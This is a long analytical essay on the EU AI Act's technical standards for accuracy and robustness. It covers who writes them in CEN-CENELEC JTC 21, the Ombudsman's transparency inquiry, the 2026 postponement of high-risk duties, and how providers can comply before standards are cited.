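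Critics of separate standards can cite JTC 21's own policy of using international work wherever possible to limit divergence and speed up delivery. The JRC acknowledged that experts had often struggled to agree on new European projects and their scope, and that this caused delays. Separate standards can also hinder trade, since a company that sells X-ray software in both Japan and the EU may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Under World Trade Organization rules, standards bodies should start from international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, and under the AI Act they should help strengthen global cooperation.

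The main argument against adopting an international standard is that the Commission might refuse to cite it after its review. JTC 21 would then have to write European changes or negotiate them with SC 42. Many of SC 42's members come from countries outside the EU and have little reason to adapt a world standard to European law.

A smaller project shows what such negotiations involve. JTC 21 had started a standard on AI-enhanced nudging (the use of AI to steer people's behaviour) and agreed to develop it internationally. According to the dashboard, this required a new proposal without the European references, and an understanding that the scope and timeline would not change. Taking the European references out of a standard on risks to rights under the EU Charter would remove much of what the Commission had asked for.

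Joint development is not always faster, either. JTC 21 approved the EN 18286 project in autumn 2024, when experts were already drafting the joint standard on logging. The European text still reached its public enquiry about three weeks earlier, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, when the logging standard was still in development. This is only one comparison, and EN 18286 had a good model in ISO/IEC 42001, from which its draft adapts five passages and copies a sixth. That borrowing also reduces the disruption to trade, because a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of its procedures.

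Indecision may have caused more delay than the writing did. According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office had signalled by May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act. In August, the dashboard still listed a project to adopt the standard, with a note that the Commission would not harmonise it. JTC 21 approved the European alternative about sixteen months after the Commission's first request, and only about seven months before the original deadline.

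Neither route offered a finished text for accuracy or robustness. According to the dashboard, there was little to add to the existing robustness overview because the subject was at "the frontier of research". Tamponi and colleagues later called that overview, the only international robustness document Europe had adopted, highly generic. For accuracy, JTC 21 had considered separate guidelines and requirements for setting thresholds but decided to cover them in the trustworthiness framework. It noted that it still had to agree on their scope and depth with the Commission and the JRC.

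### What SC 42 is adding on performance

SC 42 is now doing more work on systems themselves. Its ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing, with planned parts on verification and validation, red teaming (trying to provoke failures) and the assessment of systems that generate text. Portail Qualité listed the series as under development in July 2026.

International work on testing has also been slow. An earlier project on the subject, ISO/IEC 29119-11, was already a year behind schedule by August 2024. JTC 21 was then considering adopting it and expected it to need changes for European use.

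The committee is also revising ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, which divides quality into named properties that developers and customers can specify and assess. Tamponi and colleagues use that standard's current edition to define performance as how well a system performs its intended tasks, which is very close to what the Commission means by accuracy. The current edition also lists possible threats to robustness, such as unfamiliar, biased or invalid data, deliberate attacks and environmental conditions. This is a useful checklist for the X-ray company, but it contains no test for a new scanner and no limit on how far sensitivity may fall.

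Europe adopted that edition in 2024, and JTC 21's dashboard listed it as outside the scope of the Commission's request. The revision was still in development in July 2026. A companion document, ISO/IEC 25058, gives guidance on evaluating quality, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists it among the committee's accomplishments. Because ISO/IEC 25058 is guidance, it could not give a presumption of conformity by itself.

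The testing series looks more useful to JTC 21, because a test method depends less on European law than a rule about acceptable harm does. If SC 42 finishes the series in time, the X-ray company could follow an international procedure to measure its figure of 94 in 100 and a European standard to justify the result.

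## Who writes the standards, and what do critics dispute?

A European standard for justifying the X-ray company's figure of 94 in 100 will also affect how many missed cancers and needless biopsies count as acceptable. JTC 21 makes these decisions in closed meetings and has no public list of members. Some critics want the committee to be more open and balanced, while others doubt that a private committee should make these decisions at all.

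### How an expert joins the committee

Suppose the X-ray company wants its chief engineer to help write the accuracy standard. She first has to join the national committee that follows JTC 21's work, and her country's standards body can then appoint her to a JTC 21 working group. Some national bodies charge for a seat, and her employer would normally pay the fee, her salary and her travel.

A participant's time is probably the larger expense. JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen lasted four days and had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to ETUC. Working groups also meet between plenaries, and a standard can take years to finish. A large company can spare an engineer for that long, but a charity with five employees usually can't.

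The engineer also has to follow confidentiality rules, which the European Commission described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Working documents should stay within the participating bodies. Experts may use what they hear in a meeting, but unless it appears in the official minutes, they need consent to reveal who said it or whom that person works for. This lets experts speak more freely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out which company argued for a lenient test. ETUC advises newsletter readers who want details of a draft to ask their national standards body.

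### Who votes

The engineer can influence the text but can't vote on the finished standard, because only national bodies vote. A draft has to pass both a count of those bodies and a count weighted by population. Luxembourg's vote counts as much as Germany's in the first but less than a hundredth as much in the second. So neither the small countries nor a few large ones can pass a standard on their own.

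Working groups decide by consensus, meaning that no member maintains a serious objection, though some may still dislike the text. This gives a lot of influence to people who can attend every meeting and answer every round of comments.

The EU helps fund four organisations that represent other interests in standards work. The European Commission reported their roles in JTC 21 and their average yearly funding, which covers work on all kinds of standards.

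| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental interests | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions | €833,000 |
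| ETUC | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

None of the four is a national standards body, so none can vote on the final text. To change a result, they have to persuade national committees one by one. The Commission acknowledged that the four see fragmented participation at national level as a handicap.

### How many members come from companies?

The committee has no public membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own sample of 143 members. In January 2025 it reported that 55% of them came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reproduces the main figures with the group's questions.

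Euronews (2025) reported that the members from US companies included four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. These four companies therefore had at least 13 people in the sample of 143, roughly as many as all of civil society (9%).

The Observatory could count only the members it could identify, so its sample was not random. A headcount also gives an editor who drafts half a standard the same weight as a member who never attends meetings.

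In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire that gave a different result. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts.

The two results differ less than they seem to. About 79 people in the Observatory's sample came from companies or consultancies and 64 did not. If just eight of the 79 were consultants who would have called themselves independent in the questionnaire, counting them that way would leave companies and consultancies without a majority. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on an internal platform that requires a login. How consultants are classified matters because they may have clients with an interest in the standard, and the Observatory wants them to disclose those clients.

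The Commission defends the companies' involvement on the grounds that standards need highly technical expertise and that companies will be their main users. The X-ray company's engineer, for example, probably knows better than most people how a new scanner changes an image, which is a reason to include her in writing the standard. But her employer would also benefit from an easy test, which is a reason to disclose publicly whom she works for.

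Defenders of the system can add that national bodies vote, not companies, so four Microsoft employees do not have four votes. This protects against a single company outvoting everyone else, but it does less to limit influence, because a company with offices in six countries can join six national committees and argue for the same position in each.

### When a standard becomes part of the law

Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, make it hard to argue that harmonised standards are only advice. This makes the membership of the groups that write them more important.

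The first began as a dispute over crushed stone that Irish Asphalt supplied to James Elliott Construction for a youth centre in Dublin, which later cracked. The Irish Supreme Court had to decide whether the stone met a harmonised standard, and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret such standards. In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it did, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. The court also referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of that organisation's work.

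The second ruling was about access to harmonised standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies. The Commission refused because standards bodies sell these documents and hold copyright in them, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law without buying it.

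After the 2016 ruling, the Commission revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and began citing standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It also lists its handbook on standardisation among the steps it took after the ruling, although the edition it cites dates from 2015.

The 2024 ruling did not make access automatic. According to a letter from the European Commission (2025), an applicant asked for a further list of standards on 31 May 2024, less than three months after the judgment. The applicant had to apply again in November, under a rule for people whose first request failed at least in part.

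The Commission argues that an AI standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, and the Commission has to disclose it on request. The drafts on accuracy and robustness have no such status, so the public has no right to read them until the wording is fixed. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national body during the public enquiry, which partly makes up for this. But commenters see only the proposed text, without the minutes that would explain why the committee rejected an alternative.

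### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings when it complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise the Commission on policy and legislation.

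In January 2025, the Commission told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, thought this hard to reconcile with the case law. On 26 September 2025, she opened case 1974/2025/MIK with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she put 13 questions to the Commission. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

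In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's application. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote on them. The Commission also maintained that it has no power over technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements, which in effect means it can reject a finished text but can't rewrite it.

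The Commission conceded much less on transparency. Its officials can see a member list on the standards bodies' platform, which gives only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission argued that minutes and agendas are not law, and that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

It also rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it hardly applies to disclosing them, since the X-ray company's engineer could name her employer and keep her seat.

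In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to include more groups. But access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants remained unresolved. Anjinho noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on these documents. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

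She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she made three findings in the Commission's favour:

- It had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable.
- It subjects standards to a meaningful review of their substance before approving them.
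- It is working to increase civil society's participation.

She nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that produces measures so important to EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions on how to do so. The European Ombudsman announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

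The Ombudsman therefore supported the Observatory's main concern but did not rule that the Commission had acted wrongly. She can't issue binding orders, and her mandate covers EU institutions, not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. How hard the Commission presses those two bodies will now largely determine whether anyone outside JTC 21 sees who argued for what in the accuracy standard.

### Can a private committee decide how much error is acceptable?

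Some critics think certain questions don't belong in a standards committee at all, so publishing names and minutes would not satisfy them. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU law list subjects on which standards may not support legislation, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. BEUC also wants laws to be specific enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", is probably not specific enough.

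A technical rule for a hiring tool can contain such a decision. Suppose the tool invites 30 of every 100 men to an interview and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. If a standard required the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's, the tool would just pass. If it instead allowed a gap of no more than five percentage points, the tool would fail. Engineers could write either rule, and an auditor could check both in minutes, but choosing between them means deciding how much unequal treatment a company can allow and still claim to have followed the standard.

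Supporters of a role for standards reply that many of the Act's high-risk uses are high-risk because they threaten people's rights, so a standard that ignored rights would leave out much of what the law is meant to protect. The committee's decisions also aren't final, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one after citation.

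There is also a practical argument for having the committee answer the question, since Parliament may not answer it otherwise. For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system, so the company selling the hiring tool would choose the permissible gap itself. A committee that includes trade unions and consumer groups is better placed to make that choice than one company's product team. However, a bad rule in a cited standard would give every company that followed it a presumption of conformity, which a company's private choice does not.

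A standard could avoid part of the problem by requiring the provider to report both the ratio and the gap, without specifying which result is acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging best practices in AI governance, which is a more modest task than defining what the law permits. But as with accuracy, a provider that reported both would still not know whether it had passed.

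The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes it hard for JTC 21 to choose either course. Under the checklist, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and avoid interpreting legal requirements. If the accuracy standard sets a minimum sensitivity for the X-ray software, it interprets the word "appropriate", but if it sets none, the company has a good deal of room to choose. A committee can satisfy both criteria when the law is fairly specific, but Article 15 is not.

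The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, suggests moving some of these decisions to public bodies. The Commission could write common specifications for rights and safety concerns that the standards don't cover, with support from a benchmarking institute. This would make it clearer whom to hold responsible for a threshold, but no easier to choose one. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage.

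### Does wider participation slow the work?

More participants can raise more objections, and a working group has to answer all of them. That concern probably explains why CEN-CENELEC announced a small drafting group and an optional formal vote in October 2025.

A small group can also lose time, as the failed enquiry vote on EN 18286 suggests. The working group was unanimous, but this evidently did not mean that people outside it agreed. The group might have avoided the failed vote if it had heard the main objections a year earlier, though it is unclear how many of those objections came from interests not represented in the group.

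A leading role for smaller interests does not seem to hold a standard back either. The working group that SBS convenes wrote EN 18286 and is responsible for the risk-management draft, two of the texts that are furthest along. Their subjects may be easier than accuracy, but the group's progress makes it difficult to blame the delays on outsiders.

The Commission's review of all the drafts in February 2025 points to other causes. About a dozen officials took part, and they mainly found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. An extra consumer representative is unlikely to have caused any of these. The Commission says its continuous presence in JTC 21 helps catch faults that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard, as commonly happened when it relied on outside consultants. That is good evidence for involving the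 reviewer early, but it doesn't show that involving a patients' group has the same effect.

The benefit of wider participation in accuracy standards probably depends on the clause. Patients have little to add to the formula for sensitivity, but they can help decide whether a standard should make companies report missed cancers separately from false alarms. Involving them only in such clauses would take fewer resources than asking them to follow the whole project. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a central hub to support such contributions, building on the work of ETUC and ANEC.

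Faster standards work may even widen participation. The Commission lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the main obstacles for the organisations it funds, so more of them can afford to follow the work on a standard that takes two years instead of four. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform European standardisation aims for both faster work and more representation for smaller companies. A faster timetable would make participation harder if it packed the same number of meetings into fewer months, because an organisation with one AI expert can't send that person to two working groups on the same day.

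## Should legal duties wait for the standards?

The AI Act's duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready. The case for waiting depends on whether the extra time will produce the missing standards and on what happens to people in the meantime. Other product laws are a useful guide to the first question because their standards often came late too.

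### Late standards under other product laws

Adam Leon Smith, the project editor of the EN 18286 draft, lists medical devices, radio equipment, cement and machinery as earlier cases. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, is a current case.

The Medical Device Regulation dates from 2017 and began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. The Commission cited the first standards for it in July 2021, but did not cite the one on risk management, ISO 14971, until May 2022. Until then, companies relied on what Smith calls "state-of-the-art" standards, the latest editions that experts accepted as good practice. A company could follow ISO 14971 and explain this to its notified body. This gave the company no presumption of conformity, but both sides already knew the document.

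Radio equipment is the closest precedent for the AI Act. In January 2022 the Commission published a rule that made cybersecurity compulsory for phones, baby monitors and other connected devices from August 2024. According to Smith, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products, because there was no harmonised standard. The Commission postponed the rule to August 2025 and cited the standard, EN 18031, six months before then, but with restrictions. For example, a device that lets its user go without a password is not presumed to comply on that point.

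Cement has a standard, but the committee has struggled to update it. The current edition of EN 197-1 dates from 2011, and by 2025 it had been under revision for more than a decade. Makers of the cements it lists could keep using it, but makers of newer mixes had to look for other routes, such as an individual technical assessment.

When a revised machinery directive began to apply in December 2009, the successor to EN 954-1, a standard for safety-related controls, had been available for three years. Manufacturers were still not ready for it, and the Commission let them rely on EN 954-1 until the end of 2011.

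The European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025. Its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first appeared on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in development. The first standard contains general principles, and later ones will set detailed requirements for products such as routers, smart locks and password managers.

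| Law | Duties begin | Standard | What firms did in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | May 2021 | First citations July 2021; risk management May 2022 | Followed uncited standards as the state of the art |
| Radio equipment, cybersecurity rules | August 2025, moved from August 2024 | EN 18031, cited January 2025 | Planned for outside assessment |
| Construction Products Regulation (cement) | July 2013 | EN 197-1 from 2011; revision unfinished after a decade | Used the old edition or individual assessments |
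| Machinery Directive | December 2009 | Successor to EN 954-1, published 2006 | Kept using EN 954-1 until the end of 2011 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 for the main duties | First standard published November 2026 | Are preparing without the product-specific standards |
| AI Act, Annex III uses | December 2027, moved from August 2026 | EN 18286, cited October 2026; none for accuracy or robustness | Are preparing their own evidence |

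### Is AI unusual?

The first AI standard was not slow compared with those for other EU product laws. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 about two years after the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, and the first Cyber Resilience Act standard took almost exactly as long. The Commission first cited a standard 27 months after publication for the AI Act, about three years after for the radio equipment rules, and just over four years after for medical devices. The comparison makes AI look slightly faster than it was, because JTC 21 had its first request 14 months before the law was final. Even if the Commission does not cite an accuracy standard until December 2027, 41 months after the Act's publication, that will still be quicker than the first medical device citations.

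The AI Act's original timetable was more unusual than the pace of the standards work. Legislators allowed two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of duties for Annex III uses. They allowed three years for the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act and originally three for medical devices, and the Commission allowed two and a half for radio equipment. The official plan for AI left no time to apply the standards. Slides that the Council of the EU circulated in 2025 put delivery of the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and the duties were to begin that August.

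Much of the delay therefore seems to be common across the European system, where legislators set a date before anyone knows how long the technical work will take. Medical device companies could fall back on ISO 14971, cement makers on the 2011 edition and machine builders on EN 954-1, but providers of AI systems have no earlier standard for justifying a level of accuracy or deciding how much robustness to show. Smith attributes part of the delay to the Commission asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art, and from one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory.

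Without a standard, a manufacturer of baby monitors could at least pay a notified body for a decision. The X-ray company can do the same, but the provider of a hiring tool checks its own system and has no outside body to ask before sale. A missing standard probably leaves that provider more uncertain than most firms in the earlier cases, although checking its own system spares it the cost of an outside assessment.

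### How the dates moved

In 2025 the European Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, was still talking about having standards and guidelines ready before the rules began to apply. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, instead tied the start of the duties to the availability of support. Providers of Annex III systems would have had six months to comply after the Commission decided that adequate support existed, and providers of AI in regulated products would have had twelve. If no decision came, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

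Support could include harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown to the duties without an accuracy standard, if it had considered the other measures adequate. If it had done so on 1 September 2026, for example, the duties would have started on 1 March 2027 for the hiring tool and on 1 September 2027 for the X-ray software.

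The European Parliament and Council dropped this mechanism and kept the two final dates. The X-ray company now knows when its duties begin, but that date is the latest the Commission had proposed. The postponement is 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products.

Sources differ on when legislators adopted the change, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament's research note gives 29 May 2026, but this is probably a mistake, because the official text that Parliament and the Council prepared for signature records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

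The preamble gives two main reasons for the postponement: standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Legislators concluded that starting in August 2026 risked increasing costs significantly. The second delay matters for the debate because a finished accuracy standard would not by itself have given every country an authority to enforce it.

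There is little evidence on costs. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, but that estimate covers the whole proposal, which also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and changed the rules on staff training. It did not prepare an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. That argument is hard to accept for the dates, because legislators had a different policy to choose from and replaced the Commission's floating date with a fixed one.

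Legislators also removed machinery from the products the AI Act applies to directly. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act. A late accuracy standard could therefore delay manufacturers even though most of the Act no longer applies to them.

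### Preparing for a test that does not exist yet

The main argument for waiting is that companies cannot prepare to meet standards that have not been written. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, describes the proposal's aim as preventing a gap in which companies must comply but have no technical standards. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks, which use AI to score credit, were among those relieved by the delay.

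Complying with the law before the standard is published can be expensive. Suppose the X-ray company tests its software on a total of 100 cancers from three models of scanner and reports one combined figure. If the standard then requires 100 cancers from each model, the company has to find another 200, confirm each diagnosis and go back to its notified body. A large manufacturer may already have those images, but a small one might spend a year collecting them.

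But the company can do much of the work before the standard is final. Under almost any plausible standard, it will need images with confirmed diagnoses, a record of which scanner produced each one, and a test set that shares no patients with the training data. William Fry advised its readers to continue their compliance work despite the proposal.

Waiting also can't remove the company's main uncertainty, which is probably whether finding 94 of every 100 cancers is enough. The accuracy standard is unlikely to set a minimum detection rate, so the company will have to defend that figure whether or not the standard is ready. The argument for waiting is therefore good for test procedures and reporting formats but weak for acceptance thresholds.

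### Who pays for the delay?

A delay that saves companies money can leave other people without protection. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), expressed concern about the postponement because AI was developing so quickly. They asked legislators to minimize delays and to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Pingen notes in the legal journal eucrim that they accepted that there were implementation problems but warned of the effect on fundamental rights.

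The Commission had expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal changed neither the systems covered nor the substance of the requirements. That reasoning leaves out timing. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool in early 2027 benefits little if the tool's provider has to meet the same requirements a year later.

She has some protection. Data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to the hiring tool, and the X-ray software must pass an assessment under medical device law. The loss is probably greater in hiring, because data protection and anti-discrimination law do not require the provider to test the tool's accuracy before selling it. Legislators gave Annex III uses the earlier of the two dates, which partly reflects this difference.

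For some products, the effect of the delay lasts much longer than 16 months. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the start date also moves this cut-off, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed digital omnibus on AI regulation*. The European Parliament and Council clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

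This gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements. Suppose a provider finds that its tool underrates applicants who have taken a career break, and that fixing the problem requires a major redesign. The redesign would end the exemption and subject the tool to every duty for high-risk systems, so the provider might prefer a minor adjustment that leaves part of the problem in place. The exemption lasts longest for products that nobody improves, though it is limited in practice because many providers will redesign their products anyway to keep up with competitors.

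### Does waiting reward delay?

Postponement can also weaken the incentive to finish the standards. Many of JTC 21's experts come from companies, and a company that dislikes the Act's duties would gain from slow work if the duties could not begin without the standards. There is no public evidence that anyone has stalled a draft for this reason. The failed vote on EN 18286 and the difficulty of the subject are enough to explain much of the delay.

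The Commission's proposal would have strengthened the incentive to delay. Until mid-2027, every month without a decision that support was adequate would have given providers of Annex III systems another month without duties. With a fixed date, companies go without the presumption of conformity if a standard is late, so they have a reason to want it finished. A fixed date is also easier to plan for. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the proposal's uncertain timing could make the rules more complex, although the package was supposed to simplify them.

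A fixed date only has this effect if companies believe it will hold. The EU has postponed duties for medical devices, radio equipment and AI, and it changed the AI dates less than a week before the first one. A provider could reasonably guess that legislators will postpone the AI duties again in 2027 if the accuracy standard is still missing. The regulation's preamble says the Commission should have support in place "in due time", but it faces no penalty if it does not.

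### Time does not make the duty clearer

Some critics think the postponement deals with the wrong problem. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gave itself more time.

She is largely right about the effect for Article 15, whatever one thinks of the Act's demands. Providers still have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and make systems "as resilient as possible", because legislators left both phrases unchanged when they reopened the Act. They could have required the Commission to set minimum figures for a few uses, such as cancer screening, or stated that providers may weigh resilience against accuracy. Either change would have made the standard easier to write without requiring weaker protection.

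Postponing the radio equipment rules by a year worked because manufacturers and security experts already broadly agreed on what a secure device needs, such as protected updates and access controls, so the drafters could finish in time. Even so, the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity where it thought the standard too lenient. It could do the same with an accuracy standard, for example by citing the clauses on measurement but not those on choosing a threshold.

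### How many months would remain?

Even a clear standard is of limited use if it arrives too late to apply. The accuracy draft had not reached public enquiry by early December 2026, so its enquiry will probably take place in 2027. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. The AI cybersecurity draft seems to be on a similar schedule. Its enquiry began on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. If citation then takes three months, as it did for EN 18286, the whole process will take about eleven months.

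If a draft passes its enquiry at the first attempt, the standards body could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for a later edition, which would cut the total to about seven months. The table shows how much time companies would have under each assumption.

| Enquiry opens | Route | Citation | Time left for the hiring tool | Time left for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Same pace as EN 18286 | Mid-December 2027 | None; two weeks late | 7½ months |
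| January 2027 | Shortcut | Early August 2027 | 4 months | 12 months |
| April 2027 | Same pace as EN 18286 | Mid-March 2028 | None; 3½ months late | 4½ months |
| April 2027 | Shortcut | Early November 2027 | 1 month | 9 months |
| July 2027 | Same pace as EN 18286 | Mid-June 2028 | None; 6½ months late | 1½ months |
| July 2027 | Shortcut | Early February 2028 | None; 2 months late | 6 months |
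| October 2027 | Same pace as EN 18286 | Mid-September 2028 | None; 9½ months late | None; 1½ months late |
| October 2027 | Shortcut | Early May 2028 | None; 5 months late | 3 months |

The Commission's proposal allowed companies six months for Annex III systems and twelve for regulated products, which gives a rough idea of how much time they need. No row in the table leaves six months for the hiring tool. To leave that long, the enquiry would have had to open in early November 2026, even with the shortcut. The X-ray company gets its twelve months only if the enquiry opens in January and the draft takes the shortcut. The robustness standard is at the same stage, so the same figures apply to it.

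Companies are in a somewhat better position than the table shows, because they can start before the citation. They can buy the draft when the enquiry opens, and EN 18286 was published three months before its citation. The shortcut would make an early start safer, because the enquiry draft would be very close to the final text. On the slower route, the working group might change the rule on test data after a company had collected its images.

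The slower route may also become faster. ETUC reported that JTC 21's members saw a new calendar at their November 2025 plenary, with strict time limits for dealing with comments. The Commission's early review of each draft could also shorten the final check. But earlier forecasts give little reason for confidence. MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's analysis of the proposal, noted indications from JTC 21 that the full set might not be available before December 2026. It is now December 2026, and the Commission has cited one standard.

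### Which duties could have started on time?

Legislators treated the requirements for high-risk systems almost as a single block, although some depend on standards much less than others. The X-ray company needs a test result and a page in its instructions to declare its accuracy and the metrics behind it. In 2026, it could have printed its figure of 94 in 100, along with the number of cancers tested and the scanners used. Two companies might have measured accuracy differently, and careless readers might have compared their figures anyway, but hospitals would still have known more than they do with no declaration.

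The duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness is harder to start early, because an authority would have to judge compliance case by case. With a staged start, companies might also have needed one assessment for the first group of duties and another for the rest. The national authorities were late as well. These are good reasons to postpone the full conformity assessment briefly, but not to delay every duty until the same day.

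Unless the accuracy draft moves unusually fast or legislators change the date again, the hiring tool's provider will have to comply in December 2027 without a cited standard for accuracy, much as it would have in August 2026.

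## What do companies and authorities rely on until the standards exist?

Without a cited accuracy standard, a provider has to base its case on the wording of the law, draft standards, official guidance, the rules of its own sector or an outside test. Most of these help with measurement, but very few have any legal effect, and none currently sets a minimum score for the X-ray software or the hiring tool.

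### Proof against the text of the law

Every provider of a high-risk system has to prepare technical documentation, whether or not standards exist. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, this includes the metrics for accuracy and robustness, an explanation of why those metrics suit the system, signed and dated test reports, and accuracy figures for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must also describe in detail how it met each requirement.

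Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried a self-assessment on software that recognises emotions from faces. The software comes from RIOT, an art installation showing a film whose plot changes with the visitor's expression, as captured by a webcam. They assessed it against the AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire on six subjects, and they had time to answer only the questions on reliability and fairness.

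They started with a reconstruction of the installation's original software, which chose between four emotions and was right about 54% of the time. Further testing showed that its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, compared with 25% for a program that considered all four emotions equally likely. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. So although the software was often right, it barely preferred one answer to another, which a file reporting only accuracy would not have shown.

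They then built a larger network and trained it on more varied photographs. The new version was right 68% of the time and passed the 60% minimum. The paper does not explain why the minimum was 60%, and the same software would have failed if it had been 70%. The test photographs had also changed, so some of the 14-point improvement may come from easier images.

The 60% minimum applied only to the overall figure:

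| Test images | Accuracy | Compared with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2% | Above |
| Women | 69.8% | Above |
| Men | 66.2% | Above |
| African-American people | 62% | Above |
| Blurred images | 54.9% | Below |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.6% | Below |

Autischer and colleagues accepted the result for blurred images because the installation's operators can control blur. They left the problem with older faces unsolved because they found no more training photographs and older people are not the installation's main audience. They added that other uses would require a solution before certification. Their reasoning is reasonable for an art installation, but the provider of a hiring tool could make the same argument about older applicants, and no outsider could reject it before the tool went on sale. The figure for older people is also rough, because another AI program had estimated the ages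 in the photographs.

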